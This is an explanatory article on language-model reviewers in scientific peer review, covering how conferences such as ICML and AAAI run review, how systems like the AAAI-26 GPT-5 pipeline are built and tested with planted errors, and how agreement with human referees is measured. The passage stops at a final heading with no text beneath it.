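# Language-model reviewers in scientific peer review and their agreement with human referees

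## What does a referee do, and where do language models come in?

In peer review, independent researchers called referees judge a scientific paper before a journal or conference publishes it. Referees normally work without pay, and Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that much of the load falls on graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write referee reports too. An AI reviewer is a system built on such a model that writes a review of a paper, scores the paper, or does both. A conference may use one openly, or a referee may use one without telling anyone.

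The organisers of ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, recently said that the main purpose of peer review is to separate signal from noise in a field that produces more work than anyone can read. Review also gives authors a reason to make their findings robust and shows them where the work still falls short. It makes research more credible to outsiders who must act on it but cannot assess it themselves. Institutions also rely on it when they award jobs, tenure and grants, so a referee's opinion can affect a career.

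### One paper at one conference

Machine learning researchers publish mostly through conferences. Computer science conferences review complete papers, and acceptance often counts for at least as much as journal publication. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) follows the usual review sequence, and Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) published detailed figures on its 2026 edition in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*.

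Suppose that a doctoral student and her supervisor want to present a paper there. They upload it by 28 January without their names, because reviewing is double-blind, meaning that referees do not learn who wrote the paper and authors do not learn who refereed it. If the paper gives away their identity, for example by linking to a code repository under the student's username, the organisers can immediately desk-reject it, which means turning it down for reasons other than the referees' verdict. Over the next two weeks the organisers assign papers to referees, who have "bid" for the ones they would like to read.

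According to ICML's FAQ, a referee needs roughly the research experience of a second-year graduate student in the field, plus two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author. Many referees are authors themselves, because one author of each submission has to referee other papers unless the submission is exempt. The organisers aimed for five or six papers per referee. Our student's paper will probably get about four reviews, since the 2026 main track produced 90,822 reviews for 23,918 papers. Other conferences start with fewer reviews per paper.

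The referees then have four weeks. According to ICML's instructions, their main job is to check whether the paper supports its claims, which includes verifying proofs and checking whether the experiments test the hypotheses and the conclusions follow from the results. This is often the slowest part of refereeing. Referees must read the whole body of the paper but not necessarily the appendices, where machine-learning authors tend to put their full proofs.

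Each ICML referee writes a summary, the paper's strengths and weaknesses, and a few questions whose answers could change the verdict. The referee rates soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4, and gives an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), where 4 or higher means accept. The referee also states a confidence level from 1 to 5. Level 5 is the only one whose definition includes having carefully checked the mathematics and other details, and the definition of level 3 says they were not carefully checked. Average confidence in the 2026 reviews was about 3.6, so by the referees' own account a typical review does not rest on a careful check of every detail.

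In late March the authors see the reviews and write a rebuttal of at most 5,000 characters. The referee may respond once, and the authors may answer once more. Each referee then explains in writing whether the rebuttal changed anything. Meanwhile the referees discuss the paper with its area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews. The area chair weighs the reviews rather than simply averaging the scores, writes a summary judgement and recommends a decision. More senior chairs go over the borderline cases, and four program chairs settle the final list. The student gets her answer on 30 April. ICML accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions, or 26.6%.

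Journals review papers in much the same way, but without a fixed calendar. NeurIPS (2026), which runs another large machine-learning conference, describes journals such as the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and the *Annals of Statistics* as accepting reviewed papers on a rolling schedule. An editor fills roughly the role of the area chair, and can ask for a revision and send it back to the same referees, over many months if necessary. A conference has to decide on all its papers at once, in about three months, so a surge in submissions strains it sooner, and most live trials of AI reviewing have taken place at conferences.

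### More papers than referees

Submissions to ICML nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2026, from 6,538 to 24,661, according to Kim and colleagues. The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received more than 30,000 initial submissions for its 2026 meeting, up from about 15,000 a year earlier, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). Verma gives a lower count of nearly 29,000, which is still roughly double the previous year's total. To cope, AAAI assembled a committee of over 28,000 people, nearly three times the size of the previous one.

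The pressure extends beyond conferences. arXiv, where many scientists post papers before review, received 40,363 manuscripts in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier (The Insider, 2026). Since 1 October it has limited each author to two submissions a month.

It is unclear how much of this rise is due to language models. Machine learning was growing fast before they were good enough to matter, as the ICLR organisers acknowledge. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, also decline to attribute the rise definitively to AI. They note, though, that submissions to three leading conferences climbed much faster after 2023, and that by 2024 at least 17.5% of computer-science abstracts on arXiv showed signs of AI-generated text. The tools have clearly made it easier to produce something that resembles a paper. The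 ICLR organisers write of "paper-shaped objects" from people who cannot verify their own main claims. The ICML chairs Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, complain of "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme, and say that generative AI makes the problem worse.

Recruiting more referees can only partly relieve the shortage, because a fast-growing field has many newcomers and few experts. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author on the list of referees, so those papers added to the refereeing load without supplying any referees. Among papers that went to full review, ICLR accepted them at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. For 2027 the conference has capped every author at 20 submissions and allows new authors only one paper with no qualified referee among its authors. Another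 response to the shortage is to have language models do part of the refereeing, although they have also contributed to the number of submissions.

### Why a fluent review proves little

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly computing which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. Its developers first train it on billions of pieces of text, then adjust it according to which of its answers people prefer. The training text very probably includes thousands of referee reports, since ICLR publishes all of its reviews. The model can easily reproduce the usual parts of a report, such as a courteous summary, a request for more datasets and a doubt about novelty. Many of these remarks would suit almost any paper in the field and can be written without checking a proof.

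Jayaram and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a paper on dual Banach spaces, a topic in abstract analysis, and in a single pass the model accepted a false claim. Their own system, which divides a paper into parts and uses far more computation on each, produced a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. The researchers work for Google and chose the case themselves, and single passes do catch some errors. But the example shows that a model can write a smooth report on a paper without having verified anything in particular. Two pages of specific prose from a referee used to be decent evidence that someone had spent an afternoon on the paper, but they no longer are.

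### Six jobs for a model

"AI in peer review" covers several different arrangements. Jayaram and colleagues sort them into four levels, modeled on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. A slightly finer division is helpful.

Language models can advise authors before submission. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) reviewed over 4,700 manuscripts for authors at ICML and at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. NeurIPS (2026) then offered it to authors, promising that the feedback would stay private and play no part in the review process. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, by Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, announced that ICLR 2027 would offer it too. The risk is that removing the obvious faults can make a weak paper look stronger than it is, which leaves the referee with more work.

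ICLR 2025 tried using a language model to advise referees on their draft reviews. Chen (2026) reproduces a sample message in which the organisers pass on automated suggestions to make a review "more actionable for the authors". The suggestions concerned a vague comment that the paper might not suit the conference. Referees could accept or ignore them.

**Polishing the referee's text.** The referee forms the judgement and uses the model only to improve the English. Kim and colleagues found that many venues, including *Nature* and *PNAS*, permit this kind of help and little else. ICML's 2026 policy also let some referees use a model to understand the paper, but forbade them to have it identify weaknesses, suggest an outline or write the review. A referee who asks a model to expand four bullet points into a page comes close to having it write the review, and some referees use models without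 permission.

A language model can write an extra review that is clearly labelled as AI-generated. AAAI did this for its 2026 conference, placing one such review, without a score, beside at least two human ones.

Jayaram and colleagues treat scoring a paper as a separate step from checking its proofs and experiments, because a score involves a subjective assessment. A model may be somewhat useful as a critic and still be very bad at scoring. Verma had six OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 review 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. The conference accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions, but four of the models accepted nearly all 137 papers.

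**Replacing the referee** could mean that AI writes two of a paper's four reviews, that it writes all four and a human area chair decides, or that no human is involved. Jayaram and colleagues imagine fully automated review starting somewhere with low stakes, such as a repository that hosts only papers an AI reviewer has vetted.

Evidence that a language model does one of these jobs well does not show that it does the next one well. An author can dismiss a mistaken criticism in a minute because she knows her own paper, but the same mistake in a review that settles the decision may get the paper rejected.

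| Job | Who answers for the judgement | What a test would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Advising authors | The authors | The comments are true and the papers improve |
| Advising the referee | The referee | The revised review is more specific or more accurate than the draft |
| Polishing | The referee | The text still states the referee's own view |
| Labelled extra review | Referees and area chair | It raises true points that the referees missed |
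| Scoring | Area chair | Better papers get higher scores |
| Replacing the referee | Area chair, or nobody | All of the above for reviews and scores, plus resistance to authors who try to game the system |

### Agreeing with referees and being right

Researchers usually test an AI reviewer by running it on papers that already have human scores and decisions, then measuring how closely it agrees with the human referees. The test is easy to run because past conferences supply the data. Biswas and colleagues object that existing benchmarks capture only limited aspects of reviewing, such as similarity to human scores.

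But human referees' verdicts can't be treated as correct answers. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 10% of its submissions to two separate committees, and according to figures Jayaram and colleagues quote, the committees reached different decisions on 23% of those papers. Referees also miss errors. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted. The experiment tested a single flaw, so it can't establish how often referees miss errors in general.

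Suppose a lemma in the appendix of the student's paper is false. Four referees read the body, like it and give the paper 5, 5, 4 and 4. One AI reviewer checks nothing and gives it a 5. Another works through the appendix, finds a counterexample and gives it a 2. The first AI reviewer scores higher on agreement with the referees, so researchers who rely on that measure will build more systems like it.

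The ICLR organisers say that a referee judges correctness, which they call "mostly objective" though sometimes very laborious to verify, and significance, which they call "entirely subjective", a matter of a research community's collective taste. Checking whether a system points out known errors in papers is a better test of its judgement of correctness than measuring its agreement with referees. Significance has no known answers to test against, so matching the settled opinion of many good referees is about as much as anyone could ask of a system, while matching one referee picked at random would mean little. A paper's later influence offers a partial check, but only after years.

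An overall score from 1 to 6 combines both judgements in one number. A system can therefore match it by sharing the referees' taste, by finding the same errors, or by responding to a trait that good papers tend to have, such as clear writing.

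## How is a language model made to review a paper?

The simplest way to get a review from a language model is to give a chatbot the paper and a one-line instruction, known as a prompt. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) lists twenty such prompts, from "Review this paper" to a request that the model pose as a sceptical referee. A more careful user adds the conference's guidelines and review form. Either way, the model reads the whole paper and writes the whole report in one go.

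Idahl and Ahmadi (2024), in *OpenReviewer*, tested four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 400 submissions to NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2025. They gave each model referee guidelines, a review template and the text of the submissions. On a scale from 1 to 10, the human referees' average recommendation was 5.4, while the models' averages ranged from 6.9 to 8.1. A conference that followed the model that gave the highest scores would have accepted most of the papers. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may give lower scores.

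A model can also accept a long document and still overlook details in the middle of it, as Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *TreeReview*, and scientific papers scatter their technical details widely. While building their own AI reviewer, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Beyond Imitation* that the model's understanding got worse as the input got longer. A single prompt also makes the model divide its effort among the proofs, the experiments, the earlier literature and the writing. Most developers have responded by splitting the review into parts.

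### The AAAI-26 system

Biswas and colleagues split the reviewing task into many parts for AAAI's 2026 conference, where their system reviewed 22,977 submissions in less than a day for under a dollar each. The system used OpenAI's GPT-5 at every stage. The team has described what each prompt covers but keeps the exact wording secret so that authors can't tailor their papers to it.

The system first resamples the images in the PDF to a standard resolution, because very detailed figures could exceed what the model can process at once. In early tests, the model misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF, so a text-recognition program called olmOCR also produces a plain-text copy, with the equations written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. GPT-5 receives both copies, with instructions on how to use them together.

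The model then goes through five stages, each with its own prompt. In the story stage it examines the problem, the gap in earlier work that the authors claim to fill, and whether their evidence supports the main claim. In the presentation stage it assesses clarity and organisation. In the evaluations stage it examines datasets, metrics, statistics and baselines (the rival methods that a new method has to beat). In the correctness stage it checks equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables. In the last stage, significance, it searches the web for closely related work to judge how new the paper is and which comparisons are missing. The developers told it to use only published papers in this stage, not preprints.

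During the evaluations and correctness stages, the model can also write and run Python code. If the false lemma in our student's appendix is an inequality about matrices, the model could test it on a few thousand random matrices, which is a much better check than judging whether the proof sounds plausible.

Each stage receives the findings of all the earlier ones. After the fifth stage, the model turns these findings into a draft review with a synopsis, strengths, weaknesses and references. It then checks the draft against the paper, lists unsupported claims, factual mistakes and incomplete citations, and writes a final version. The developers' standing instructions tell the model not to give a score or recommendation.

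Before the reviews went out, a second OpenAI model, o4-mini, screened them for offensive language, signs of bias, missing sections and anything that revealed the authors' identities. People inspected every review it flagged and found several papers that broke anonymity, for example by including acknowledgments. But o4-mini did not have the papers, so it could not detect false criticisms. The developers manually checked the stage outputs for the first 30% of papers. For the rest, the main check of a review against its paper was the self-critique, in which GPT-5 assessed its own work.

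The developers also checked the references in 100 of the reviews. A commercial detection tool flagged ten of the 1,356 citations, but manual inspection found only one real mistake, an existing paper credited to the wrong venue. Invented references, a well-known failing of earlier models, were therefore not much of a problem here.

### Planting 783 errors

A review without a score can't be compared with the referees' scores. Biswas and colleagues instead tested whether their system points out errors whose locations they already knew. They call the test SPECS, after the initials of the five stages.

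They started with 120 papers from the previous year's AAAI conference whose LaTeX source was on arXiv. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, edited the source of each paper to introduce errors of five types, one for each of the five stages. An evaluations error, for instance, might be a missing baseline or a misinterpreted result. The researchers kept an edit only if the passage it replaced was in the file and the altered paper still compiled. That left 783 altered papers, each with one planted error.

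The full system and a model with a single review prompt then reviewed all of them. A judge model decided whether each review had explicitly identified the specific planted error, and it had to support its verdict with a passage from the review. The detection rate is the share of planted errors that the reviews caught.

The full system caught 500 of the 783 errors and the single prompt caught 336. The table also gives the detection rate of the stage aimed at each type of error, and the results of a small audit in which two people judged whether each of 35 planted errors was serious enough for a referee to raise.

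| Type of error | Number planted | Single prompt | Matching stage alone | Final review | Serious, according to both auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 173 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 159 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 144 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 154 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 3 of 7 |
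| All | 783 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 22 of 35 |

The improvement over the single prompt is large and statistically significant for every type of error, though smallest for presentation and correctness. The single prompt already caught 61% of the correctness errors, and the correctness stage alone, even with Python, was not significantly better statistically. The final review was, probably because the other stages also catch some mathematical errors. Dedicated stages helped most with story and significance errors, which require a reader to understand the paper's purpose or know the related literature.

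Significance errors are the only type that the final review caught less often than the matching stage did, 69 of 154 against 82. Biswas and colleagues explain that the model had found some of these errors but failed to mention them explicitly when it wrote the review. They don't say why. The model may have left out points it considered minor, and the auditors might have agreed, since they found only three of seven significance errors serious. But they took presentation errors no more seriously, and the final review caught more of those than the matching stage did. The self-critique may instead have removed the significance errors. A complaint that a paper ignores a rival method rests on outside literature, so a model that checks its draft against the paper alone may judge the complaint unsupported. Both explanations are guesses. Whatever the cause, splitting a review into stages means that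 findings can be lost when the results are combined.

The detection rate of 0.64 is not a reliable estimate of the share of real errors that the system would find. GPT-5.4 planted the errors, so they are the kind that a language model thinks of, and the models that looked for them came from the same company. The two auditors agreed that nine of the 35 errors they checked were too minor to mention. The original papers are also public, so a reviewer with web search could in principle find the errors by comparing versions. Above all, the detection rate ignores false alarms, so a review with forty objections can score higher than a review with five good ones. Participants in the AAAI-26 pilot complained about long reviews full of minor points.

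The judge model is less of a worry, because two other people checked 40 of its verdicts and agreed with 39. The sample is small, but a judge that was wrong a quarter of the time would be very unlikely to do this well.

### Which part of the design does the work?

SPECS compares a single prompt with a system that has more prompts, more computation, extra tools and a round of self-correction, so it can't show how much each of these contributed. Teo and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on a different design, in which the model reads the paper several times before it writes anything.

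One system has the model read a paper in three passes, following a well-known guide for students on how to read research papers. On the first pass the model outlines the type of work, what it builds on, what it contributes, and whether its assumptions look valid. On the second it fills in the outline with evidence from the text and notes weaknesses. On the third it picks a few of those points and writes the review, with a score. A smaller model summarises the appendix, and another can search the literature. The design prioritises understanding, on the theory that a model that follows the paper's argument will detect sentences that contradict it.

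The researchers planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 published papers and counted how many each system caught, again with a model as judge. Three of the results came from the same underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4:

- A simple review prompt caught 16% of the contradictions.
- The three passes caught 28%.
- The three passes merged into one long prompt caught 25%, on a subset of the papers and at about a third of the cost.

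So most of the gain remained without separate passes. Teo and colleagues conclude that what matters is directing the model to understand the paper before judging it, and their results mostly support this. The choice of model mattered about as much. The simple prompt caught only 6% of contradictions when run on an older OpenAI model with long papers cut short. Repetition helped even more. When the system wrote four reviews and a contradiction counted as caught if any of them mentioned it, the rate rose to 41%. Four reviews presumably also contain more false alarms, which this test does not count either.

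Two details show how much a designer's choices shape a review. The main model sees the appendix only as a summary of its experiments and implementation details, so it would almost certainly miss the student's false lemma. The final prompt also tells the model to ignore weaknesses concerning "unrealistic experimental results", probably because a model trained on older literature tends to find new results implausible. But a referee who followed that instruction would miss some cases of fraud.

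Human raters looked at 50 of the contradictions that Teo and colleagues planted and found that 34% did not flow naturally from the surrounding sentences, which should make them easier to spot than real mistakes. When Teo and colleagues gave the system real papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error, it raised a similar problem in only 26% of them. Most of those papers were in mathematics and physics rather than machine learning, so the artificial wording is probably not the only cause of the drop.

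### Question trees, committees and reruns

Chang and colleagues' TreeReview handles long papers by asking narrower questions before one big question at the end. One copy of the model receives only the title, abstract and table of contents, and breaks the review into at most five broad questions, on novelty or method for example. It splits each of these into up to four narrower questions, and each of those into up to three, which makes at most 60 questions at the bottom of the tree. The developers use only an outline at this stage because they want exploratory questions that don't simply follow the text.

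A second copy of the model then answers the questions, starting with the narrowest. For each of these, the system selects the three most relevant passages of the paper, about a thousand tokens (word fragments) each, and the model must cite evidence from them. The model combines these answers to answer the broader questions, and may add up to two follow-up questions wherever the evidence looks thin. It sees the full paper again only at the end, when it uses the paper and all the main answers to write the review.

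This design optimises coverage and detail while limiting token use. It used 80% fewer tokens than a rival in which many models exchange messages. In a test on 80 conference papers, another model rated its reviews about 12% higher for specificity than those of the best competitor, and expert readers also preferred them. The researchers did not measure how many known errors it finds. The tree could miss an error that shows only when two distant passages are read together, if the system picks just one of them.

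Other designs simulate a whole review committee. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) treats these as a separate family, because many of their developers want to study peer review rather than produce the best possible review. *AgentReview* (2024), for example, uses prompts to assign characters, such as a "responsible" referee, an "irresponsible" one who writes hasty reviews, and an "authoritarian" area chair who mostly ignores the referees. Researchers can swap characters to see how the decisions change. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), which builds on *AgentReview*, one model plays every role. Three referees review a paper, simulated authors reply, the referees revise their reviews, and an area chair sums up. The average score determines whether the paper is accepted.

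Committees can also serve a practical purpose. The automated reviewer in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) writes several reviews using the NeurIPS guidelines and some examples of human reviews, and a model acting as area chair merges them. In *Discuss More, Comment Less*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulate six referees, some academic and some from industry, who consult different sources, question one another and take a weighted vote before a chair writes the result. This committee is meant to give feedback that improves a paper, and the researchers report that two automated research systems wrote better papers with its feedback, which contained fewer comments.

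A committee of model referees is useful if its members differ. Averaging their opinions reduces random variation, such as a harsh score that a second attempt would not repeat, but it does not correct a mistake that the model makes every time. If one model plays every role, a prompt that calls one referee an expert in optimisation does not give it knowledge that the others lack. Zhou and colleagues use a more convincing way to make referees differ, which is to give them different sources to search.

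All of these systems judge the manuscript, sometimes with help from the literature. *PaperDoctor* (2026) describes one that also takes the authors' code and data. It ranks the experiments by their importance to the paper's claims, reruns as many as the computing budget allows, and reports any published number it could not reproduce. Few human referees have time for that. This approach works only when authors supply working code, and a failed rerun may be due to the setup rather than the science.

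### Training on referees' reports

A developer can also change the model instead of the instructions. Idahl and Ahmadi trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on 79,000 reviews that human referees had written for ICLR and NeurIPS. This training adjusts the parameters to make the referee's actual words more probable, given the paper. The resulting model, OpenReviewer, was no longer too generous on average. Its mean recommendation on the 400 test papers was 5.4, the same as the referees'. It matched at least one referee's recommendation on 55.5% of the papers, compared with 23.8% for GPT-4o.

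Training on human reviews teaches a model to imitate referees, including their mistakes. Four referees liked our student's paper and missed the false lemma. If her paper were in the training set, their reviews would be treated as correct, and the model would learn to review similar papers favourably. The lemma wouldn't even be in the model's input, because Idahl and Ahmadi removed all the appendices. They acknowledge that similarity to human reviews may not always mean quality.

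Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepReview*, tried to teach a model the reasoning behind a review as well as its wording. They collected 13,378 ICLR papers with their reviews and rebuttals, and used other language models to rewrite this material as a sequence of steps. The first step compares the paper with about ten related papers. The next combines the referees' comments and uses the authors' replies to turn criticisms into concrete suggestions. The last checks each comment for supporting evidence in the paper and assigns the comment a confidence level. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model to reproduce the whole sequence. The evidence check improves on copying reviews because it can remove a referee's unfounded complaints, but it starts from what the referees wrote, so it is less likely to supply a criticism that all of them missed.

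The researchers evaluated the trained model by how close its ratings came to the referees' and by having Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking choose the better of two reviews. On ICLR 2024 papers, Gemini chose the trained model's review over one by OpenAI's o1 in 88% of comparisons. On technical accuracy, though, it chose the trained model's review in only 25% and o1's in 12%, and rated the rest as ties. Gemini had also written some of the training data, so it may have favored reviews in its own style.

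Teo and colleagues' results suggest that the AI reviewer that writes most like human referees is not always the best at finding faults. Of the AI reviewers they compared, AgentReview wrote the reviews closest in wording to the human ones, but it caught 6% of the planted contradictions. Their own system caught 41%, though its reviews were less like the referees' on most measures. The two systems ran on different models, which accounts for part of the gap.

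Training a model to find faults would require many papers with known errors. Referees' reports can't provide these, since nobody has a list of what the referees missed. Withdrawn papers can provide real errors, but there are few such papers, and authors often explain the withdrawal in a single vague sentence. Planted errors are easy to produce and can be specified exactly, but a model trained on them might mostly learn to recognise sentences that another model has edited.

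## How is agreement measured, and how well do human referees agree with each other?

OpenReviewer, a model that Idahl and Ahmadi trained on referees' reports, gave the same recommendation as at least one referee on 55.5% of its test papers. Whether that is good depends on the human baseline, which is how often two referees match each other. Researchers measure agreement in several ways, and a reviewer can do well on one measure and badly on another.

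### Correlation

The Pearson correlation, r, shows whether two reviewers' scores rise and fall together. Let x be one reviewer's score for a paper and y the other's. For each paper, work out how far x lies above or below that reviewer's average (x̄), do the same for y, and multiply the two. Then add up the products and divide by a term that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

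Correlation doesn't measure generosity, because the formula subtracts each reviewer's average. A reviewer who gives every paper three points more than a referee does has a perfect correlation of 1 with that referee, but might accept almost everything. Squeezing all of a reviewer's scores into the range from 6 to 7 doesn't change the correlation either, as long as the gaps between scores stay in proportion.

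The Spearman correlation, ρ, compares only the order in which two reviewers place the papers. If there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of papers and d is the difference between a paper's two ranks. Referees choose from a handful of possible scores, so ties are common. In that case researchers give tied papers their average rank and calculate the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Spearman ignores generosity and compression too, and also the size of the gaps between papers.

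Studies of human referees often report the intraclass correlation (ICC) instead, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers rather than between referees of the same paper. Unlike r, the ICC falls if some referees are habitually harsher than others. Otherwise, the two are about equal.

### Verdicts

Cohen's kappa, κ, compares verdicts such as accept and reject. Two referees who reject most papers will often agree by luck, so kappa subtracts the agreement that luck would produce:

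κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of papers on which the two give the same verdict, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each accepted as many papers as it actually did but picked them at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two referees each accept 10 papers out of 100 and give the same verdict on 90. They would agree on 82 by chance, so κ is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. If each accepted 50 papers and they still agreed on 90, κ would be 0.80. The same rate of agreement therefore gives a much lower κ at a selective venue. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of a German journal, argues for this reason that the standard κ makes refereeing look less reliable than it is. Measured with an alternative version of κ, the journal's referees agreed substantially about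 acceptance, though not about rejection.

Kappa also depends on the cutoff between accept and reject. A reviewer who ranks papers sensibly but gives nearly all of them a 6 or 7 will have a κ close to 0 if 6 means accept. Kappa also varies with the sample of papers. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) tested one automated scoring method and got a κ of 0.27 on 232 ICLR papers with evenly spread scores, but 0.08 on all 11,513 scored submissions, which cluster near the borderline.

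AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, compares scores with decisions. Pair every accepted paper with every rejected one and count the pairs in which the accepted paper has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC doesn't use a score threshold for acceptance, so it can't detect score inflation. It also treats the conference's decisions as correct. If a set has many very strong and very weak papers, the easy comparisons between them can hide poor judgement of borderline papers.

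### Closeness, and a scorer who knows nothing

Some studies report how close two scores are, which is easy to understand:

closeness = 1 − |x − y| / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

One human baseline compares each referee's score with the average of the other referees' scores. If three referees give a paper 3, 5 and 8 on a scale from 1 to 10, the 3 is 3.5 points from the others' average of 6.5, the 5 is half a point from 5.5, and the 8 is 4 points from 4. The average gap is 2.67 points. Dividing that by the scale's 9-point range and subtracting the result from 1 gives a closeness of about 0.70.

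A scorer that gives every paper 5.5 without reading it differs from the same three averages by 1, 0 and 1.5 points. Its closeness is therefore about 0.91, well above the 0.70 that the referees reach with each other. Its closeness is higher because averages lie near the middle of the scale. It would be lower than the referees' on a paper that all three gave an 8, but such papers are uncommon. The constant scorer's κ against the referees' verdicts is 0, its AUROC is 0.5, and its correlation is undefined because its scores never vary.

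*DeepInstructor* (2026) compares the scores of 112,001 pairs of ICLR referees who reviewed the same paper. The scores were identical in 33.9% of pairs, two points apart in 46.3%, and four or more points apart in 19.7%. On a scale from 0 to 10, that gives an average closeness of up to 0.83, which sounds like solid agreement even though most pairs gave different scores. A study that reports closeness should at least report how well a constant answer does.

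### Criticisms

Measuring whether two reviews raise the same points is harder, because somebody has to decide what counts as the same point. A typical method is to split each review into separate criticisms and match them up, often with a language model as the matcher. The overlap is then

overlap = criticisms that both reviews raise / criticisms in one of the reviews

The measured overlap between two reviews depends on which review's total is the denominator. If one review makes forty objections and a referee makes five, the longer review will cover most of the referee's points, but the matches will be a small share of the forty. Some researchers divide the number of shared criticisms by the number of distinct criticisms in both reviews combined, which penalises long lists.

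Another method compares the themes of reviews. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, represented the meaning of each weakness in a set of reviews as a list of numbers, then used an algorithm to sort the weaknesses into 14 groups, such as insufficient comparison with baselines. This shows what different reviewers tend to complain about, but two weaknesses in the same group may concern different baselines. Like agreement on scores, overlap doesn't count a correct criticism that every referee missed.

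### The same papers before two committees

The best evidence on human agreement comes from two experiments at NeurIPS that put papers through the whole review process twice. In 2014 the program chairs randomly picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions and randomly divided the referees into two groups. Each group reviewed the 170 papers, read the rebuttals to its own reviews and made its own decisions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*.

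*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 10% of a much larger pool of papers. They assigned two area chairs and twice the usual number of referees to each chosen paper, then split these people at random between two copies of it. The committees did not know that a second copy existed, but the authors did and had instructions to answer each set of reviews separately.

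| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the results | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |
| Share of rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| κ, calculated from the counts | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Correlation of the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

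The 2021 committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, a real but modest improvement on the 35.1% expected if they had accepted papers at random. Rerunning the review would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. Agreement was worst on the papers picked for talks or short "spotlight" presentations. One committee picked 29 and the other 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

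Some of the disagreement is mild. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go the other way, and counting those cases as agreement lowers the disagreement rate to 16.0%. In a survey of area chairs and senior area chairs whose committees had disagreed, 48% of responses rated the paper borderline, 45% favored the respondent's own committee's decision, and 7% favored the other committee's. But in 24 cases, both committees were unanimous and reached opposite decisions. Some disagreements arose because one committee missed a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had found.

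The 23.0% probably understates the disagreement in one way, because it treats 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews as agreements. Without them the rate is 26.6%. The 23.0% may overstate the disagreement in another way, because some authors put more effort into answering the committee that liked their paper better. For 50 papers they replied only to the copy with the higher scores, so the two committees had different information. These uneven replies may also be why the duplicated papers had a lower acceptance rate than the rest, 22.7% against 25.8%.

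Cortes and Lawrence also asked whether the 2014 scores predicted how often other researchers cited the papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

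This evidence is weaker than it looks because accepted papers have a narrow range of high scores, which lowers any correlation, and citations reflect fashion and publicity as well as quality. For ICLR 2025, Huang and Zhou found a stronger correlation between referees' average scores and citations, 0.57 overall and 0.43 among accepted papers. But they deliberately included many papers with extreme scores, and their sample of 126 included only papers with at least one citation and a formal record in a database. They also cite an earlier study of ICLR 2020 that found correlations of 0.17 among accepted posters and 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn papers. Referees' scores probably carry some information about later influence, but not much about the ranking of good papers.

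Cortes and Lawrence warn about aiming for consistency, since two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and both be wrong. If mistakes are inevitable, they argue, it may be better for committees to make different ones, so that no type of paper is always rejected. A single AI reviewer that judged every paper would be very consistent in this sense.

### How well could a perfect reviewer do?

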